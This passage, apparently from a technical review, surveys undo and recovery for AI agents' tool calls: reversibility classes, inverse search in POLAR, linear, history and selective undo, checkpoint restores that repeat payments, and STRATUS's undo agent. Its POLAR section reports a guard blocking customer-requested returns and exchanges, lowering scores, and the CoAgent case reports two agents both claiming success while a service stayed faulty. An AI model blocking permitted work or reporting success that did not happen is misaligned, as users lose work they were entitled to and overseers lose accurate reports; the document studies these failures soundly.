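A tool's worst effect determines its class, and a tool missing from the registry counts as R4 unless its server is trusted and supplies hints. The class can also depend on the arguments. A database tool that accepts any command is dangerous in general but harmless for certain simple queries. Waghmare and Sufi warn against crude rules, because a command that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, can still call a function that changes something.

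R1 corresponds to the three requirements for exact restoration from the first section. If a tool lacks only a record of the prior state, a company can move it into R1 by saving that state itself. The company must specify what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. Before each call, it must also confirm that the copy exists, or the tool returns to its original class.

To compare the classes with MCP's hints, Waghmare and Sufi translated hints into classes by a fixed rule. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tool became R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest R1. This was possible for 481 tools, and the translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of them, about a quarter. The translated class was more severe in 85 of these cases, 81 of which were open-world tools that the rule had made R4. The 33 cases where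 it was less severe are more worrying, because they include ten tools hinted as read-only but classed as irreversible in the registry. No combination of hints can produce R2, so the 118 disagreements include all 13 of the compared tools that are R2 in the registry.

These figures compare one set of labels with another, and the registry's labels are only drafts. The review matched them on 75 of 148 ratings, but this is weak evidence about their accuracy because the reviewer, Sufi, approved 139 of the 148 in batches after an AI had proposed them. Agreement was also very uneven. The review left 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. It moved 15 of the R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. Both depend on a company's setup,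 so a public registry's R1 labels may never be right for everyone.

### When the documented undo leaves something behind

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six real tools on small test projects and databases, then tried to reverse what each had done. Recovery often worked when nobody else had touched the data. For example, Git's commit tool saves a new version of a project. Its documented inverse, a "soft reset", removes that version without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything the researchers measured.

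The soft reset did not fully reverse a commit made during a merge. While someone is combining two lines of work, Git keeps markers that record the merge in progress. When Waghmare and Sufi committed at that point and then ran the soft reset, the files and version history returned to their earlier state, but the markers were gone. A person looking at the files would see nothing wrong. However, the next commit would be an ordinary one, with no record that the second line of work had been merged.

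Another test involved Git's staging area, which holds the changes for the next commit. A person can stage a file and then keep editing it, so the staged version can differ from the one in the working folder. A reset clears the staged version. The obvious way to undo the reset is to stage the file again, but in the test this staged the newer version and did not restore the older one.

Two more tests used SQLite, a small database program. Dropping a newly created table normally returned the database to its original state, except when the table numbered its rows automatically. In that case SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, and dropping the new table left the internal one behind, empty and probably harmless.

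In the remaining case, rollback failed completely. Databases let a program make changes provisionally and then either commit them or cancel them with a command called ROLLBACK. The tool for updating rows committed its changes before it returned a result, so by the time an agent could send ROLLBACK, it was too late to cancel them. When the researchers had saved the old values first, they could still reverse the update and restore the rows exactly. The registry's R4 label for this tool is reasonable for a company that doesn't save the old values.

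Whether the undo worked depended on the project's state as well as the tool. This counts against a stronger claim in *Revisable by Design*, that each task has a ratio that depends only on its tools and is known before execution begins. The commit tool has the same name and takes the same arguments during a merge as at any other time.

Tests with web browsers support the same conclusion. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and used the browser's command to reopen it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box. Safari did not, although the setup there was somewhat different. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons. An agent that closes a tab to tidy up could lose a person's draft or do no harm, depending on the browser and how the page is built.

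The researchers ran all these tests on a few projects that they chose as likely to be informative. The tests show that a documented undo can fail, but not how often.

### Searching for an inverse before the action

A registry depends on someone labelling every tool in advance. *POLAR* describes a system that also starts from handwritten labels, but uses them to look for an inverse each time an agent proposes a change. If the system finds no good enough inverse, it blocks the call.

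The person who sets up POLAR records how each tool's effects can be reversed. Another tool may reverse them exactly, or the same tool may do so under some condition, and both of these score close to 1. A partial remedy scores less, according to what it costs. An action that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside scores 0. For a sequence π of undo steps u, each with a score φ(u), the overall score is that of the weakest step:

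φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR allows the call if the score is at least 0.80. Three undo steps that score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 give a score of 0.81, so POLAR allows the call. If the agent's plan also includes an email, the score falls to 0.

Airline bookings show why exact inverses are scarce. Cancelling a reservation and booking the same flight again does not restore the original state, because the new booking has a different reservation number. POLAR's airline labels contain no pair of tools that exactly reverse each other.

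The researchers tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Each model attempted 150 runs in each setting, and its average score could range from 0 to 1. POLAR raised the average in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On the airline tasks, four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two that had done best without POLAR lost 0.07 and 0.12. The largest loss was in retail, where the average for gpt-oss-120B, one of those two, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

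Judging by the log of blocked calls, the retail losses probably occurred because POLAR often stopped agents from processing returns and exchanges. It blocked these actions because they have effects outside the shop's records. Although they can be hard to reverse, customers ask for them, and processing them may be the right thing to do.

It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse produced the airline gains. One variation allowed only exact inverses. The airline has none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change the agent tried to make. One of the weaker models still gained 0.087 over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. For that model, refusing almost everything worked about as well as searching for inverses. The changes it tried to make must often have been wrong, so anything that blocked them would have helped.

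POLAR never runs the inverses it finds, so its score reflects only what its labels imply about recovery. The Git tests give reason for caution, because a label could correctly name the soft reset as the inverse of a commit but miss the one case where the reset leaves a difference. Where a copy of the data is available, running the inverse on it would be a stronger check.

### The file edit and the table update

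The company in the example could protect two of the agent's four calls with complete command objects. The program that runs the tools should save the copies, because an agent may skip that step, and should store them where the agent cannot delete them.

For the file that holds the customer list, the simplest record is a copy of the whole file made just before the edit. The file is only 2 megabytes, and restoring the copy reverses every merge at once, along with any unexpected side effects inside the file. If the copy fails, the program should not run the edit. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the system withheld the edit every time it could not save the earlier version. When it could, the original was restored exactly, provided nobody had edited the file since.

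Restoring a copy of the file is a clumsy way to reverse only the merge of the father and daughter. To make this easier, the program should also record each merge as its own command, with both original entries, and group all 40 under a single command for the whole edit, as Amulet groups the steps of a Cut. This takes only 16 extra kilobytes, which the program has to save before anyone knows which merge is wrong.

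The shared table is different, because the sales staff keep using it and the company cannot simply replace it with an old copy. Here the program should save the old value of each cell that the agent changes. For one customer, the record might contain:

- **Action:** set customer 52's phone number to 555-0199
- **Prior state:** 555-0142
- **Reverse:** set the number to 555-0142, if it is still 555-0199

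The condition in the last line prevents the reversal from overwriting a correction a salesperson has made since. Waghmare and Sufi used a conditional update like this to restore the rows that ROLLBACK could not.

The program should read the old value and write the new one in a single database transaction, if the tool allows it. Otherwise a salesperson could change the number between the two steps, and the saved value would be out of date. The company should also check whether the table has any triggers. If changing a phone number also updates a courier's records, restoring the number in the table may leave the courier calling the wrong one.

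## Going back in order: linear and history undo

The company can now store each change to its file and table with a way to reverse it, but it also needs an order in which to reverse the changes. Most programs start with the latest action and work backwards, because each inverse then starts from exactly the state its action produced. Designers differ more over how to redo what was undone. A person who has undone too much may want some of it back, and may have done something new in the meantime.

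### One history and five kinds of undo

Suppose someone takes five actions, A to E, and regrets the last two. They undo E and D and take a new action, F. Then they realise the two actions they undid were right. Whether they can recover D and E depends on the kind of undo. Prakash and Knister compare several kinds using a history like this one.

Single-step undo, found in Bravo and the text editor vi, reverses only the latest action. The person can undo E but not D, and a second undo usually brings E back. Once the person does F, they can no longer undo E.

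In linear undo with redo, the program keeps the whole list of actions and a pointer to the next one to undo. Interlisp worked this way. If a user carries out A B C D E, undoes E and D, and then carries out F, they can still redo D, which gives A B C F D. They cannot return to A B C D E, because D now comes after F. To remove F, they must undo D and F, then repeat D and E by hand.

Many programs use a restricted version that empties the redo list when the person does anything new. Word 6 did this in the 1990s, and the specification for the design tool Grida includes the same rule and deliberately excludes branching histories. Here, doing F clears D and E from the redo list, so the person can undo F, C, B and A but cannot redo D or E.

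Vitter (1984), in *US&R*, proposed keeping the history as a tree. F starts a new branch after C, while D and E stay on the old one, so the person can undo F and then redo D and E. The name stands for undo, skip and redo, where skipping means leaving out an action while moving forward. From C, the person could skip D and redo E, which produces A B C E, a state that never existed before. But E may not work properly without D, a problem that selective undo shares. If a skip or redo could mean several things, the program lists them and lets the person choose. The text editor Vim still has such a tree (Vim, *The undo tree*).

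History undo, used in the Emacs editor, never removes anything from the list of actions. To undo E, Emacs appends its inverse, written E⁻¹. If the person undoes E and D and then does F, the list becomes A B C D E E⁻¹ D⁻¹ F. Three more undos append F⁻¹, D and E, and the document returns to its state after the first five actions.

| Kind of undo | Earlier states still within reach after F |
|---|---|
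| Single-step (can take back only E before F) | A B C D |
| Linear, with redo | The start, A, A B, A B C |
| Linear, emptying the redo list | The same four |
| Tree-based | All six, including A B C D E |
| History | All six |

In practice, programs also limit how much they store. Word 6 kept 100 commands, and Emacs has a limit in bytes.

Emacs does all this with a single command, but it is hard to follow. According to GNU's manual, consecutive undos go further back. Any other command, even moving the cursor, ends the run, and the next undo starts reversing the earlier undos. Someone who moves the cursor to look around partway through may therefore find the changes they undid coming back. A separate command, undo-only, avoids this.

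Mancini and colleagues complain that no amount of experimenting seems to reveal the rule behind undo in Emacs. They compare it to a video recorder that keeps recording while you rewind, and think people might cope better if Emacs presented it that way. Prakash and Knister report the opposite, that most users find history undo simple and intuitive. Neither group ran an experiment to test this.

### Executed and pending commands

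Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984) devised a model that makes these designs easier to compare. *Concepts and Implications of Interactive Recovery* describes their undo facility as a script of commands that a person can modify and run again. They built it into COPE, a program for writing software. The model has three lists. The user history contains everything the person did, including each press of undo. The active script contains the commands now in effect, and running it from the start would produce the current document. The pending script contains the commands waiting for redo.

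In the restricted kind of linear undo, the lists change like this:

| Latest action | User history | Active script | Pending script |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A B C D E | A B C D E | (empty) |
| undo | A B C D E undo | A B C D | E |
| undo | A B C D E undo undo | A B C | D E |
| redo | A B C D E undo undo redo | A B C D | E |
| F | A B C D E undo undo redo F | A B C D F | (empty) |

The user history only grows, but a program that follows this model doesn't have to store it. Word 6 needed only the other two lists.

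The last row shows what Mancini and colleagues call a commitment point, a moment when a decision becomes irrevocable. In a program without undo, every command is a commitment point. With single-step undo, each new command makes the one before it permanent. In the table, F makes the undoing of E permanent. History undo keeps every undo in the record, where it can itself be reversed, so the only commitment points are those caused by limited storage.

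### Why undo cannot treat itself like any other command

It would be convenient if undo followed two rules:

1. Any command followed by undo leaves the program exactly as it was.
2. Undo followed by undo also leaves the program exactly as it was.

Mancini and colleagues give a short proof that no program with more than two states can follow both.

Command a leads from some state s to state p, and command b leads from s to state q. By the first rule, undo leads back to s from either p or q. By the second rule, pressing undo again must return the person to whichever of the two they came from. But undo can lead from s to only one state, so p and q are the same state.

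Since a and b could be any commands, every command available in s leads to the same state, p. The same argument applies from p, where undo leads to s, so every command in p leads to s. The program therefore has at most two states, and every command switches between them, as with a light switch. A word processor has more than two states, so it doesn't fit this description.

Many people object that they have used a program that follows both rules. In vi and Word 5, a person who types a word and presses undo gets the old page back, and pressing undo twice changes nothing. The catch is that the proof concerns the program's full state, and not just the page. These programs keep two versions of the document, the previous one and the current one, and undo swaps them. Suppose the page was empty, then read "hi", and the person adds "everybody":

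- Before the command, the program stores (empty, hi).
- After the command, it stores (hi, hi everybody).
- After undo, it stores (hi everybody, hi).

The page shows "hi" again, but the empty page is no longer in memory. The second rule holds exactly, but the first holds only for what the person can see.

Designers therefore have to choose what "undo the undo" means. In vi, it means redo, and a person can go back only one step. In a program with no redo, where each undo goes one step further back, the first rule holds exactly, but only because the program discards the undone command. Most current programs add a separate redo command. In Emacs, the result depends on whether the person did anything between the two undos.

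A person can find out whether a program uses linear or history undo by pressing the key and looking at the result. An agent that calls a tool named "undo" may get back only a message that the call succeeded. If it calls the tool again to make sure, it might restore the error or also remove a correct action. Developers can avoid this by having the agent name the state it wants, such as "checkpoint 12", because asking for the same checkpoint twice in a row has the same result as asking once.

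### Whether undo encourages risk

Dix and colleagues argue that undo, which is supposed to make mistakes less harmful, may also lead to more of them. People who trust undo try things they would otherwise avoid, which is fine as long as undo works. If it works 99% of the time, they will sometimes take a risk because they trust undo and then find that it fails.

Their first example is Word 5.1. Someone who deleted a passage and then switched from normal view to page layout could still undo the deletion. If they switched to outline view instead, Word greyed out the undo command. A person who had relied on undo for months would have had little reason to expect this.

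Wright, Monk and Harrison also used Word 5.1 in their 1992 experiments, in which people had trouble predicting what undo would do. Dix and colleagues attribute this difficulty to how Word grouped actions. Word treated a short run of typing as one action and did the same with most dialog boxes. People still found undo useful, perhaps because the grouping usually matched what they thought of as their last action.

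Word 6 fixed the problem with outline view and allowed 100 steps of undo, but Dix and colleagues describe a new danger that came with the longer undo list. A writer notices an error, opens the undo menu and scrolls too far, so Word undoes everything and shows a blank page. Redo could still restore the text, but on the way to the redo button, the writer's hand brushes the space bar. Word treats the space as a new command and empties the redo list, so up to 100 commands are lost. To prevent this, Dix and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation after a large undo. History undo would also have prevented the loss, because the space would have been one more action to reverse.

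The space-bar story is hypothetical, and Dix and colleagues give no count of how often such things happen. Simple arithmetic suggests that a reliable undo is still well worth having. Suppose that without undo, a person makes ten serious errors a year and suffers from all ten. If undo repairs 99% of errors, they would have to make 1,000 a year to suffer from ten again, and few people become that reckless. Dix and colleagues accept that an imperfect undo may be better than none overall, but they argue that some losses would never have happened without undo.

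The same arithmetic is less reassuring for someone who delegates to an agent. If recovery works for only 80% of an agent's errors, fifty errors cause as much loss as ten would without any recovery. A person who believes that checkpoints cover everything might let an agent run unattended for a day, and it could easily take five times as many actions as they would have allowed under supervision. They also make this decision once for thousands of tool calls and may not see the result until much later, whereas a careless writer quickly finds out that undo has failed. Examples from Word can't show whether checkpoints really lead people to give agents more freedom.

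Some developers want agents to take more risks. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that repairs cloud services. They say one benefit of undo is that an agent can attempt ambitious repairs and learn from the outcome. This makes sense if undo covers everything the agent does.

### What a checkpoint restores

Many agent systems let an operator restore a checkpoint, which returns the agent to an earlier point so it can try again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor and two toolkits for building agents, LangGraph and Google's ADK. Restoring a checkpoint amounts to linear undo in one large step, since everything after the checkpoint is undone at once.

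Other designs resemble the tree and the ever-growing list. According to *MatOS* (2026), LangGraph can also start a new branch from a saved state, and DeepSeek Harness, another system for running agents, recovers from an event log that it only adds to.

Going back to a checkpoint restores only what the checkpoint contains. Cutting back the agent's context does not reverse what the agent did outside it. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google warns in its ADK documentation that rewinding cannot undo external side effects.

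Suppose the company rewinds its agent to just before the first of the four tool calls, using a checkpoint that holds the context and the project folder:

- The context no longer contains any trace of the four calls.
- The customer file returns to its earlier state, and so does the folder of old exports if it was inside the project folder.
- The shared table keeps the agent's changes, because it is on another server.
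- The emails stay in the customers' inboxes.

The agent is now worse informed than before the rewind. If it reads the shared table, it will find its own edits there, but nothing in its context will identify them as its own. It may then treat its errors as the company's original data and "correct" the restored file to match.

Designers of a shared program also have to decide whose history an agent's actions belong to. Grida's specification keeps an agent's changes out of the user's undo list, as it does with changes by other people. So a user who sees the agent make a mistake and presses undo will reverse their own last edit instead. Cursor's users have reported the opposite problem, that restoring a checkpoint for one agent also reverted the work of other agents.

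An agent that goes back in order must also decide how far to go. *Revisable by Design* has a rule for when the user changes the request while the agent is working. The system finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse, then returns to the point just before it. Stopping later would leave the conflict in place, and going back further would waste more good work. In 1,008 test runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from restarting the task, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer steps.

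Those tests used simulated tools that were already correctly labeled by how reversible they were, and real tools often lack such labels. The rule also undoes everything after the conflict, including steps that were fine. It starts only when the user sends a correction, so it would not help with a wrong merge that nobody has noticed.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

The mismatch between an agent's context and the world can cost money. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500, a later step fails, and the system restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent's context no longer shows the payment, so the agent pays again.

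Ordinary programs also repeat requests after a crash. The standard defence is to attach a unique reference to each payment, so the bank can ignore a second request with the same reference. This works if the program sends exactly the same request again. But a language model writes the request anew, and if it also makes up a new reference, the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to give its most predictable output does not fully solve this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

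Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The payment went through twice in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. They had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the tests show how the error arises but not how often it would happen in practice. Their survey of 12 agent systems suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. For all 12, they found reports of faults in how tool calls took effect, such as emails sent again and tools run twice after a resume. None of the systems guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once.

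One-time approvals have a similar weakness. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, restoring an earlier checkpoint can bring the used approval back into the agent's context. A service that keeps its own list of used approvals will reject it, as the simulated service did when the researchers gave it such a list.

In the script model, restoring a checkpoint shortens both the user history and the active script. The remedy is to keep a full history where a restore cannot erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent is repeating an earlier payment, the program returns the saved reply without sending the money again. If the call differs in substance, such as a different recipient, the program blocks it until the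 agent explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng and colleagues tested the problem but had not yet built this solution, and the second model could misjudge whether two payments are the same.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) formally defines what a system must guarantee when it resumes from a checkpoint, using a computer-checked model, and tests five agent frameworks against those guarantees. It also provides a fix for the component that saves checkpoints. The paper describes another system, Crab, which gives a restored agent saved replies so that the agent does not repeat completed actions.

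For simple payments, it may be easier for the program that runs the tools to derive the reference from the invoice number, so that the model never chooses it. A restored agent would then send the same reference, and the bank would recognise it. The company could likewise give each customer's notification a fixed identifier and have its mail program block duplicates.

### STRATUS: going back without a person

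In the examples so far, a person or a crash triggers the return to an earlier state. STRATUS decides when to go back by itself. It repairs faults in cloud services, where a failed repair can easily make things worse. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and a fourth, the undo agent, reverses failed attempts.

STRATUS judges each attempt by a severity score:

severity = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

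The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. If every weight is 1, a service with ten alerts, three broken guarantees and two unhealthy machines scores 15.

An attempt works as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS puts the command, the affected part of the system and that part's earlier state on a stack.
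3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If it is higher, the undo agent works down the stack from the latest change to the first and restores each earlier state. The repair agent can then try another plan.

The severity score may rise during an attempt. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent moves work off a machine, and the score rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program. The score rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

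The undo agent follows the stack mechanically, and Chen and colleagues concede that it is "arguably not intelligent". It doesn't need to be, because Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud services, takes a description of the desired state and makes whatever changes are needed to reach it. STRATUS can therefore undo a change by giving Kubernetes the old description. It refuses or replaces actions it cannot reverse. For instance, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS can move it to a backup disk instead.

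Chen and colleagues prove that the severity score after an attempt never exceeds the score at the start. Each attempt either leaves the score no higher or ends with a return to the earlier state, so the score can't rise over many attempts. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with the outside world. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. The other agents never see a score of 30, but customers who try to use the service at that moment may well notice the problem.

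To find out how much undo contributes, they ran STRATUS with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated faults, with some features switched off:

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% solved | 11.1% solved |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% solved | 50% solved |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 69.2% solved | 50% solved |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped STRATUS little unless it first undid the failed attempt. It solved nine problems with undo and three without. The best competing agent solved six, in about a quarter of the time.

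On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the problems, restarting the failed components made the simulated fault disappear, and restarting does little damage that would need undoing. A real fault, such as a wrong setting, would probably survive a restart. Undo seems to help when failed attempts leave damage that interferes with later ones, though with so few problems the size of the benefit is uncertain. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might choose the right repair on the first try more often and need undo less.

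*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, recommends safety rules that allow agents' actions to be rolled back. It cites only one study, STRATUS, for that recommendation.

Chen and colleagues argue that undo still matters on ITBench because side effects that trigger no alert could build up without it. But their own rule would keep many of these side effects. If an attempt clears two alerts and also damages a setting that no alert covers, the severity falls and STRATUS keeps both changes.

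The wrong merge in the customer list would survive in the same way, because it sets off no alert. The sales staff also break the rule that only one party may change the data at a time. The company could lock them out of the shared table for the hour the agent needs, but not for the days before the daughter writes to complain.

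## Reversing one action and keeping the later ones: selective undo

By the time the daughter writes to complain, the sales staff have worked in the shared table for days. Linear undo could reverse the wrong merge only by also undoing everything they did after it. Selective undo reverses one chosen earlier action and leaves the later ones in place. Programmers already do this by hand when they remove an old change from their code and keep newer ones. Selective undo is needed more with agents, because several agents and people may write to the same files and tables, and a fault may surface only after a lot of later work.

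Prakash and Knister define the goal of selective undo as leaving the document as it would have been if the chosen action had never happened but all the others had. Choudhary and Dewan set the same requirement for programs that several people share in *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model*.

### Moving an action to the end of the history

Suppose a document reads "abcd". One person inserts x at position 4, which gives "abcxd", and a colleague then inserts y at position 1, which gives "yabcxd". The first person now wants to undo the x. The editor has to delete the character at position 5, because inserting the y moved the x there. Deleting the character at position 4, where the x was originally inserted, would remove the c.

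To work this out, Prakash and Knister's algorithm needs three functions, which the editor's programmers must write:

- **Conflict(A, B)** is true if two neighbouring actions cannot change places. For example, nobody can resize a circle before drawing it.
- **Transpose(A, B)** swaps two actions that do not conflict and adjusts them, so that doing B′ and then A′ has the same result as doing A and then B.
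- **Inverse(A)** gives the action that cancels A.

The algorithm moves the chosen action towards the end of the history, one swap at a time, and then runs the inverse of the adjusted action. Here it needs only one swap:

Transpose(insert x at 4, insert y at 1) = (insert y at 1, insert x at 5)

If the y had come first, the x would have gone in at position 5. Undoing the x therefore means deleting the character at position 5, which leaves "yabcd", as if nobody had typed the x.

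To undo A in a longer history A B C, the algorithm swaps A with B and then swaps the adjusted A with C. If it meets a conflict, it stops and reports the conflicting action, unless someone has already undone that action. It does all the swapping on a copy of the history, so the document changes only once, at the end. A program could instead undo C, B and A and then redo B and C, but colleagues would briefly see their own work disappear. Someone looking for a customer's order in a live sales table, for example, might not find it.

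Agents that edit spreadsheets can have the same problem with shifting positions. If an agent's record reads "row 52, old number 555-0142" and someone later inserts a row above it, restoring row 52 gives the old number to the wrong customer. Identifying the customer by a permanent ID in the record avoids this, and the swaps need no adjustment.

### Actions that touch the same thing

Prakash and Knister use a circle to show what happens if a program ignores conflicts. The circle starts with a radius of 6. Someone doubles the radius to 12, and someone then sets it to 4. To undo the doubling, a careless program halves the current radius and produces a circle of radius 2, a size it never had before. Undoing both actions doesn't reliably help either:

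- If the program undoes the doubling first, the radius goes from 4 to 2, and undoing the second action then restores the saved value of 12.
- If it undoes the second action first, the radius goes from 4 to 12 and then to 6, which is correct.

Under Prakash and Knister's rule for drawings, any two changes to the same circle conflict, so the program would refuse to undo the doubling alone. This is safe but stricter than the goal requires. Without the doubling, the second action would still have set the radius to 4, so undoing the doubling should leave the circle as it is.

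Refusing too many undos also causes problems. DistEdit, the toolkit for shared text editors in which Prakash and Knister tested their algorithm, at first treated changes to neighbouring characters as conflicts. If Ann deleted several adjacent characters one at a time and Bob then typed next to the gap, Ann could not undo her last deletion because it conflicted with Bob's typing, and she could not undo the earlier ones because each conflicted with the next. Users found these refusals frustrating and usually could not see the reason for them.

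Prakash and Knister then loosened the rule, and undo began to give wrong results. In one case, when someone deleted b and c from "abcd" and then undid both deletions, the text came back as "acbd". They fixed this by storing a unique marker with each action to record exactly where in the text it belonged. A developer who writes conflict rules for an agent's tools faces the same choice between refusing harmless reversals and allowing damaging ones, and usually has no users who would report either problem.

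### Running the inverse now or replaying the history

Berlage takes the inverse approach in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*. The program applies the reversal of the chosen command to the current state, if the reversal makes sense there, and ignores the commands that came after it. Berlage argues that this is more natural for users, who can see the current state but may not remember the history.

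The other approach treats the history as a script. The program returns to the point before the chosen action, skips that action and runs the later ones again. Myers, Lai and colleagues built this into a painting program called Aquamarine, described in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications*. Each action in the program's history has a checkbox, and unticking the box removes that action's effect from the picture.

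The approaches differ when a later action depended on the one removed:

| History | Action to undo | Run the inverse now | Replay without the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a circle of radius 6, then set the radius to 4 | The doubling | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
| Draw a star, then copy it | The drawing | The copy stays | There is nothing to copy, so the copy disappears |
| Draw a star, recolour it, then copy it | The recolouring | The copy keeps the new colour | The copy has the old colour |

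Myers and colleagues asked nine Photoshop users about the two star cases. All nine thought the copies should stay when the original star disappeared, which favours the inverse approach. But eight expected the copies to change colour along with the original, which favours the script. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most users agreed that their preference depended on the situation. So no single rule would have matched what even these nine people wanted.

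Aquamarine uses the script approach because many painting actions have no inverse that works later. Suppose someone paints a blue shirt, fills it with a new colour and then draws over parts of it. Filling it with blue again would recolour only some of the shirt and might spread into shapes added since. Replaying the script without the original fill avoids this problem. But if the person instead removes the painting of the shirt, the fill still runs at the same point, which is now background, and typically floods the whole canvas.

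Myers and colleagues considered cancelling the undo in such cases, removing the fill as well, or letting it run. They chose to let it run and to highlight later actions that might conflict. All eight people who tried Aquamarine found the script approach understandable and generally preferable, but the flooded background surprised them all.

### Replaying what an agent did

Replaying a script is riskier when its commands have effects outside the program. Myers and colleagues note that replay must not save the file again each time, and painting programs avoid this by leaving saving out of the undo history. An agent's history may consist largely of commands with outside effects. A simple replay of the company's agent run without the wrong merge would email all the other customers a second time.

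*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes a script-style method for removing one piece of information from a running agent. The system finds the point where the information first had an effect, restores a checkpoint from just before it and reruns the later steps. It takes the results of read-only tools from a log or a saved copy of the environment. For tools with real consequences, it only simulates the call and reuses the original call's identifier to prevent a second payment or email.

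Edits that people made to the table after the agent acted are harder to replay. A program can repeat the keystrokes of a salesperson who changed an address, but the salesperson might have typed something else without the agent's error. The inverse approach is therefore usually more practical for a shared table, provided the program checks for later changes.

### Tests with later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested several such checks on files. In each test, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit. They compared three methods. The simplest restored a saved copy of the whole file, and a more cautious one did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after the edit, and as it is now, and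 combines changes that do not overlap.

| Later change by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Undo deferred, later work kept |

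Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests that had any. Waghmare and Sufi point out that these would count as perfect recoveries if the result were compared only with the starting file. Deferring is safer, but it leaves the agent's mistake in the file until someone deals with it.

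In Git, the undo instruction was ambiguous because a soft reset moves back one step from whichever commit is the latest. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's work was not lost, because the file stayed on disk. A check prevented this error by deferring the undo if the agent's commit was no longer the latest. Git also has a revert command, which adds a new commit that reverses a chosen earlier one.

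The results with SQLite depended on how precisely the undo targeted the agent's change. Simply dropping the agent's table erased a later row, while a guard that deferred the drop kept it. For updates to existing rows, the conditional reversal worked when someone had since changed a different row, but if they had changed the same row, it matched nothing and left the later value in place.

Waghmare and Sufi always let one writer finish before the next began, so they did not test what happens if someone saves a file between the check and the restoration.

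### Dependence through reading

All these checks detect two changes to the same thing. They would miss a case that Prakash and Knister describe, in which one author rewrites a paper's abstract, and a second author reads it and then edits a different part. If the first author undoes the rewrite, the second author's edit may no longer fit the paper.

An editor may not need to treat this as a conflict. Abowd and Dix proposed that a system should allow an undo if the user could achieve the same effect by ordinary editing. The first author could retype the old abstract, so by this principle the editor should allow the undo. Prakash and Knister's experience with DistEdit supported the principle. It seems reasonable for two authors who will both reread the paper before submitting it, but an agent may finish its task and never look at the file again.

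This case also shows a problem with the goal of selective undo. The second author might not have made that edit if nobody had rewritten the abstract. Restoring the old abstract and keeping the edit, as selective undo is supposed to do, would then produce a paper that neither author would have written.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure between two agents on a group of networked computers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software. The other had to make a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version it was running. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version number just before the first repaired that service. Both reported success, but the copy was left with the faulty version, even though the agents had never written to the same object.

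Correcting faulty data does not correct an agent that has already read it. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that used a computer model's predictions to choose which chemical compounds to send for heart-safety testing. Faulty graphics processors had silently altered some of the predictions, which changed the agent's decision in 39 of 102 requests. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it recovered none of the 39 decisions. Restoring the agent's whole state from before it read the file, then giving it the correct predictions, recovered all 39.

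In the previous section, rewinding the agent's context left the shared table wrong. Here the file was right, but the context was still wrong. Restoring the state also required the agent to redo its work, which used about 29,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per request, on top of the 44,000 it had used on the faulty numbers.

### What a log of reads can show

An agent reads data through tool calls, so a program between the agent and the data can record everything the agent fetches. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, uses such a log to catch outdated reads. When an agent tries to save its work, S-Bus rejects the save if anything the agent fetched has since changed, and the agent must read again. In one experiment without this check, 590 of 639 saves came from agents with an outdated view of the shared text. With the check, none of 638 did.

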